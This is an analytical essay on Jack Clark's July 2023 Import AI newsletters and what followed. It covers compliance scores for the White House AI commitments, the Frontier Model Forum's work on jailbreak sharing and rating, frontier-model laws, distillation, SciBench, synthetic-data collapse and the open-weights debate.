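By then people had begun to review the first year. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy". Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw some good practices in the companies' own products but thought the companies were nowhere near good governance or broader protection of rights.

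Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed assessment in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each with wording from the official text. On red-teaming, for instance, they asked whether a company tested internally, whether it used outsiders and whether the tests covered all the listed risks. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence on every indicator. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on about 76 per cent of the initial scores, which is some indication of how unclear the promises were.

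The companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta both scored 67 per cent, and Apple came last with 13. The original seven companies averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 for the group that joined in September 2023.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling | 92% |
| Public reports | 64% |
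| Research on social risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's challenges | 35% |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Weight security | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for weight security differ only because the paper gives Palantir zero for this commitment in one place and full marks in another. Weight security is the weakest area by either figure, and at least ten companies scored zero on it. The score for labelling is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks. Among the eight that do make them, the average was still 84 per cent, which fits Ng's view that this promise was easier to measure than the others.

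The indicator most relevant to Clark's argument about state capacity is whether a company gave the government information that it did not give the public. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this for only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Except for the commitment on public reports, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a company with excellent security may have good reason to keep the details private. A score of zero therefore does not show that a company left its weights unprotected, but it does mean the public could not tell whether it had, eighteen months after a promise that was meant to earn public trust. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the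 first seven companies did better because their practices already fitted the text.

All six members of the Forum scored higher than every other company, averaging 74 per cent compared with 41 per cent for the rest. Membership itself helped with an indicator on sharing information about risks, but one indicator is worth only about three points. Most of the gap probably reflects which companies joined, since the Forum admits rich developers with established safety teams.

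Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that matched its actions to its promises. In March 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its site. Clark responded that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic now has a page on its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, which groups them by subject because the frameworks it has signed overlap so much.

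### Binding rules on the same ground

The commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and the European Union, California and New York now have laws on frontier models. These laws identify the models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, rather than by the commitments' phrase "more powerful than the current industry frontier". *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York, so the EU law covers models trained with as little as a tenth of the computing. The EU requires developers of the models it covers to test them for serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. These duties overlap with the commitments on testing, security and public reports.

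No comparable federal law exists in the United States. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but not the voluntary commitments, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to limit the states' power to regulate AI. Federal controls have been unpredictable. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and then lifted the restrictions on 30 June 2026. The 2023 text does not specify whose regulations would end the commitments, so a company could argue either that state and European laws have replaced them or that they still apply.

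### The Forum from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the Forum appointed its first executive director, Chris Meserole, who had worked on technology policy at the Brookings Institution. At the same time, its members and several philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to a new AI Safety Fund, The Decoder reported. The Forum admitted Amazon and Meta in May 2024 and has had six members since. Inflection, the other company among the seven that first made the White House commitments, never joined.

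The fund grew to $12 million. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant supported a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Many of the questions include original photographs and microscope images. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test, so here the Forum funded the kind of evaluation Clark had found missing. The sums are small, though, and the Forum's own revenue in its 2025 financial year was $3 million, far less than the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

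Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards). It gave no figures, and confidentiality makes the claim hard to check. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies next and to build further channels "as needed", including to governments, which its founders had planned to include from the start.

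The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports up to July 2026, on subjects such as dangerous-capability thresholds, outside assessments and security for AI agents. It also lists five responses to US government consultations and one appearance before Congress, a modest record for a lobby. If the Forum influences regulation, it probably does so mainly through the reports, which present its members' own practices as "best practices" that legislators can copy.

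The Frontier Model Forum's latest project, from November 2026, is a system for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it with CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Under the system, described in the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Developers can then fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December.

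Three of the Forum's founders now want a body with a bigger role. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

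According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the new body would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors. That would fill some of the gaps that critics found in the 2023 commitments, but the companies have not said how it would enforce anything. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was about who writes them. Cohere signed the commitments but does not belong to the Forum.

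## What the two July issues reported and what they left out

Issue 335 of *Import AI* came out on 31 July 2023, five days after the founding of the Frontier Model Forum. It covered a science test for language models, image models that got worse when trained on images they had generated, a processor designed by software, and Meta's release of Llama 2. Issue 334, three weeks earlier, covered making models smaller and investment in AI.

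### Training a small model on its own mistakes

Large models are expensive to run and too big for a phone. Engineers can get round this with distillation, training a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). The student usually learns from a fixed collection of texts, often generated by the teacher. In use, though, it has to continue from its own output, including mistakes that weren't in its training texts, and one bad word early in an answer can spoil the rest.

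Clark covered a Google DeepMind method called Generalized Knowledge Distillation, which lets the student practise on its own writing. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe a cycle with three steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. For each token in the answer (a word or part of a word), the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
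3. The training software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the training uses the student's own answers. At 0, the student learns only from the fixed collection.

Engineers also have to choose how to measure the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The common choice, forward KL divergence, adds up P × log(P/Q) over all possible tokens, where P is the teacher's probability for a token and Q is the student's. The penalty is large when the student gives a very low probability to a token that is plausible under the teacher. A small student therefore spreads its probability too widely and sometimes writes things the teacher never would. Reverse KL swaps P and Q, which keeps the student to outputs that are likely under the teacher but makes its answers less varied.

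Clark quoted the researchers' view that objectives such as reverse KL suit language models better. In a later version of the paper, they wrote more cautiously that the best choice seems to depend on the task. The experiments were small by 2023 standards, with a teacher of about 3 billion weights and students of 77 million to 800 million. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much as with older distillation methods on summarising, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

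*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) still uses the method as one of three state-of-the-art techniques, and researchers were still publishing on the same family of methods in 2026, for example in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Clark was interested in the economics. He expected small models to turn up in surprising places because people use more of something when it gets cheaper.

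### $2.8 billion

Issue 334 also had a special section on four deals.

| Company | Amount | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| MosaicML | $1.3 billion | Databricks bought it, probably mostly with its own stock |
| Inflection | $1.3 billion | New investment, to pay for a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips |
| Mistral | $113 million | New investment in a company four weeks old |
| Reka | $58 million | New investment in a company founded by former DeepMind, Facebook and Google researchers |

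These add up to $2.771 billion, which Clark rounded to $2.8 billion. Only $1.471 billion of that was new capital, because the purchase of MosaicML mainly changed who owned the company.

Clark expected the amounts to keep rising, because each time a large company showed that a bigger model could make money, its competitors would need more capital to buy the computing power to match it. He predicted that by 2025 the sums going into AI in 2023 would look "laughably small".

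He was almost certainly right, though the phrase sets no threshold. In 2024, Clark covered plans for a $100 billion supercomputer in *Import AI 367*. In March 2025, OpenAI announced $40 billion in new funding, about 27 times what Inflection, Mistral and Reka had raised together. These are single projects and deals, and a strict test would compare annual totals, but only a very unusual year elsewhere in the industry would reverse the result.

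### The papers in issue 335

The science test, *SCIBENCH* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), contains 695 university-level problems from physics, chemistry and mathematics textbooks. The researchers avoided multiple choice so that a model could not guess, and chose material that was hard to find online as plain text so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. GPT-4 solved 16.81 per cent of the problems unaided, and 35.80 per cent when the researchers had it reason step by step and run code.

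Clark reported these figures correctly. A worked example in the paper shows why neither step-by-step reasoning nor code was enough. The problem is to find the ratio of the energy a glowing body gives off at two wavelengths. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4 found the right formula but got the arithmetic wrong. When it used code for the arithmetic, it put one of the wavelengths on the wrong side of a fraction.

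Clark liked the test because it was hard but not impossible for models. He thought it could track progress over the coming months, and would have said years if models didn't master new tests so quickly. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 72.1 per cent on SciBench and GPT-5 scored 72.0. Models still had room to improve after two years, but all six in the comparison scored between 66 and 73 per cent at their higher effort setting, so the test no longer distinguished leading models very well. Scores from different versions need to be compared with care, because a later version of *SciBench* (2023) gives GPT-4 33.79 per cent without worked examples or tools, twice its original result. Models mastered another science test, GPQA, sooner. *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on it in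 November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92 per cent two years later.

The second item was about synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model has produced. In June, Clark (2023), in *Import AI 333*, had covered evidence that training a model only on such material breaks it. The new study, which Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues later published at a conference as *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), compared three ways of training one generation of models after another:

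- In the fully synthetic loop, each generation learns only from the output of earlier ones. Either the quality or the variety of its output declines.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, a fixed stock of real data stays in the mix. This delays the decline without preventing it.
- In the fresh data loop, each generation also gets new real data. With enough of it, there is no decline.

Clark compared synthetic data to salt because the researchers found that a modest amount mixed with fresh data could improve a model, while too much harmed it. He described the loops accurately, but he wrote about "AI models" in general and did not mention that the experiments used image generators, so a reader could easily have thought the result covered chatbots.

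Later work gives less reason to worry about collapse. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) cites a finding that the augmentation loop need not collapse if the share of synthetic data is low enough. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes other remedies, such as keeping the data from all earlier generations or having a verifier choose which synthetic examples to use. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* calls the fear of collapse overstated, at least for now. The original warning applies best to a developer who keeps training a model on its own unfiltered output, which developers have good reason to avoid.

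The third item described how Chinese researchers had used AI to design a working processor in five hours. Their software never saw a circuit diagram. It looked at examples of what goes into a processor and what comes out, and searched for logic that would turn one into the other. The team had the chip made and ran Linux on it. It performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from 1991, and by the researchers' estimate a human team would have needed about 5,000 hours. (The five hours were on an undisclosed number of computers, so the thousandfold saving is in time and not necessarily in cost.)

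Clark thought the result mattered for national security. Countries sell each other equipment while keeping its inner workings secret, and he thought a buyer might one day copy a sealed chip by feeding it inputs and recording the results. The experiment did not demonstrate this. The team's processor matched the 486 in speed but was not a copy of it. It followed RISC-V, a published standard, and someone trying to clone a secret chip would have no such standard to work from. AI chip design has since advanced. By July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 had designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

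### Llama 2 as an experiment

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, the day Clark spoke to the Security Council. He described it as easily the most capable model with freely available weights, though not as good as closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. Later SciBench results showed the same gap. With no examples or tools, the largest Llama 2 model solved 2.41 per cent of the problems, Claude 2 solved 14.94 per cent and GPT-4 solved 33.79 per cent.

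Clark reported Meta's argument that a broad release would spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible and make the AI ecosystem safer. To download the model, users had to accept a licence and get a link from Meta. Microsoft also offered it on its cloud service, with tools for filtering content. Others made similar arguments for openness that summer. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, said the benefits of open source could outweigh the potential for misuse. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which began giving grants to open-source developers in August, argued that open research gives people a more complete understanding of the technology.

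Clark thought Meta's views were controversial but was glad the company had acted on them, because a release was "the best way to generate evidence" about whether they were true. This was generous of a competitor's co-founder, and it fits his general preference for measurement over argument.

Meta's release is also an odd experiment, because nobody can stop it if it goes badly. Holly Elmore, who organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco offices that autumn, objected that anyone can modify released models and that "they cannot be recalled". Clark (2023) quoted her in *Import AI 343* and predicted that such disputes would stay confusing until people had a clear idea of what safety means. The evidence is lopsided too, because Meta can count downloads and point to useful products, but someone who uses a private copy to write scams has no reason to report it.

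Clark was already aware of the loss of control that Elmore described. He wrote in July that the licence would bind only people who chose to comply, and that the weights would end up on file-sharing networks whatever Meta did. More interestingly, he pointed out that testers can study what a model does before its release, but once the weights are public they would have to study the model plus any data that anyone might train it on, which nobody can test in full. This is a problem for the evaluation programme he had proposed in his taskforce essay, though he did not make the connection.

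He then compared the internet to an atmosphere. Image generators had already changed the pictures people see online, and text generators had changed what people read and what bots can do. Every deployment adds to a sort of "internet climate change", and releasing weights is the most extreme case. Clark concluded that a company with enough money for computers and enough skill to use them can alter "the commons" for everyone, and that "no one will (or can?) stop you".

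Much of this also applies to Anthropic. It had the money and the skill, it was deploying Claude on the same internet, and nobody had voted on that either. The difference is that Anthropic could withdraw or change Claude, which is a good argument for APIs. But the company still makes that decision, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. In September, Clark (2023) called the dispute a "culture war" in *Import AI 339* and listed Anthropic among the companies on the proprietary side. The July item mentions Claude 2 without identifying it as Anthropic's model.

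### Open weights in 2026

Llama 2 fails nearly all of a set of university science problems, so its release is weak evidence on whether it is safe to publish a model that can break into computer networks. Nobody has traced a catastrophe to Llama 2, which is reassuring about that model but not about more capable ones.

The open models that followed are a better test, and they are much closer to the closed models. In *OckBench* (2025), which compares models on coding, science and mathematics, DeepSeek's V4-Pro gets 80 per cent right overall, Claude Opus 4.7 gets 83 and GPT-5.5 at its highest setting gets 90. The DeepSeek model produces almost ten times as much text as Claude to reach its answers, yet costs about a third as much. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open models trail the closed ones by only a few months in hacking.

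The evidence supports both sides of the debate over open models. They have given people a cheap alternative to a few American companies, as their supporters hoped, but they also limit how long a closed developer's safeguards can help. It therefore matters whether defenders can use the few months before open models catch up, and whether open models help them find and repair flaws faster than they help attackers. Llama 2 didn't settle either question, and an answer for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

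Willison describes an open letter, dated 24 July 2026 and led by Microsoft, in which 235 companies defended open weights. Nvidia and Amazon signed, and OpenAI added its name later. The letter warns that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Willison reads it as an attempt to prevent American limits on open models.

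Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks, and authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States. The company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it wanted the authorities to crack down on "industrial-scale distillation operations".

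Clark's company and much of the industry came into conflict over the technique he had presented in issue 334 as a way to make models cheaper. The letter defends distillation to policymakers as a common and legitimate method that should not be confused with misappropriation. An outsider usually can't get the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which Generalized Knowledge Distillation needs, but can still use the older method of training on a model's answers. Clark had seen this possibility by August 2023, when he ended issue 337 with a short story in which customers ask a forecasting company what it would take to clone a model when they can see only its inputs and outputs.

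Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic loses customers to cheap imitations, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Clark's question about who could stop a company is also harder to answer now, because there are many such companies. Several of the most important are in China, so an American rule could restrain Meta but would do little about DeepSeek.

### What issue 335 left out

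The copy of issue 335 on Clark's site does not mention the UN briefing, the White House commitments or the Frontier Model Forum. This claim does not cover the version published first on Substack, which may differ, or what Clark told readers in August.

The gap is most noticeable in the item on Llama 2. Three days after the release, Meta signed the White House commitments, which were deliberately written to leave it free to publish weights. That would have been useful context for the complaint that nobody could stop such a company from publishing them.

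One possible explanation is that *Import AI* is mainly a digest of research, not of diplomatic meetings or corporate pledges. But this format didn't keep Clark from covering politics. He opened issue 334 with the British taskforce, set out the aims of Britain's AI summit in issue 339, and reported on a new AI centre at the US National Security Agency in issue 343.

Clark may also have left out the UN briefing because he had already posted his remarks separately. That wouldn't explain why he left out the commitments or the Forum, and three weeks earlier he had used the newsletter to point readers to another essay on the site where he posted the remarks.

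A third possible explanation is that Clark's employer took part in the events, so praise from him would have looked like advertising and criticism might have caused trouble at work. Or he may have been short of time because of his newborn, whom he mentions in the notes to the issue's short story. None of these explanations is established.

### "Why I am confused about AI"

In the preface to his UN remarks, Clark promised to write more about the concentration of power. His closest follow-up that summer was a list of things that confused him about AI, published on 21 August in *Import AI 337*. He thought people were looking at the same information and reaching completely different conclusions about what to do.

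The first question was whether a few large companies should develop AI or a much wider group. On some views of safety, fewer developers are better because they are easier to monitor. People who worry about concentrated power, or about "authoritarianism-with-a-friendly-face", tend to want many. In July Clark had treated safety and power as linked problems. By August he was presenting them as conflicting, and he did not say which side he would choose. He also did not mention his own "public option" from the taskforce essay.

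Clark then asked how far safety can justify coercion. The more confident people are that disaster is likely and near, the more comfortable they become with strict controls on who may build or use AI, and some would go as far as bombing data centres. He accepted that this makes sense if the premises are true. He also thought safety was a real issue, because he had seen AI systems behave in confusing ways that were hard to correct and considered the methods for aligning and understanding them immature. But he kept wondering whether there were ways to make AI safer "without making profound sacrifices on access or inclusivity", and admitted that there might not be.

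Many proposals for governing AI assume that the most capable models need enormous clusters of computers, which governments can find and control. Clark pointed out that training was getting cheaper, altering an existing model was already very cheap, and researchers were learning to train across computers far apart. If these trends continued, even a government willing to use coercion might have no large cluster to seize. He returned to this point in issue 367, which covered a Google method for training one model across scattered groups of machines that he described as breaking AI policy.

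He also asked how much permission developers need from society before changing it irrevocably. This extends the complaint about Llama 2 to the whole industry, including companies that keep their weights private.

Clark ended by writing about his own position. He was uneasy about having some influence over AI, because he thought most frightening things start with a small group deciding how things should work. He didn't see keeping quiet as a solution, since he would then be a bystander who criticises events without trying to change them. He concluded that people with influence should act with fear and self-doubt, and remember that those who think themselves good can do a lot of damage. He describes the problem honestly, but his answer relies on powerful people restraining themselves, and three weeks earlier he had worried about Meta because nobody else could restrain it.

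His view on slower, more orderly progress has since changed considerably. In August 2023 he wondered whether wanting it was "more like a political aesthetic desire" than something that made sense, but within three years he had signed "Pacing the Frontier".
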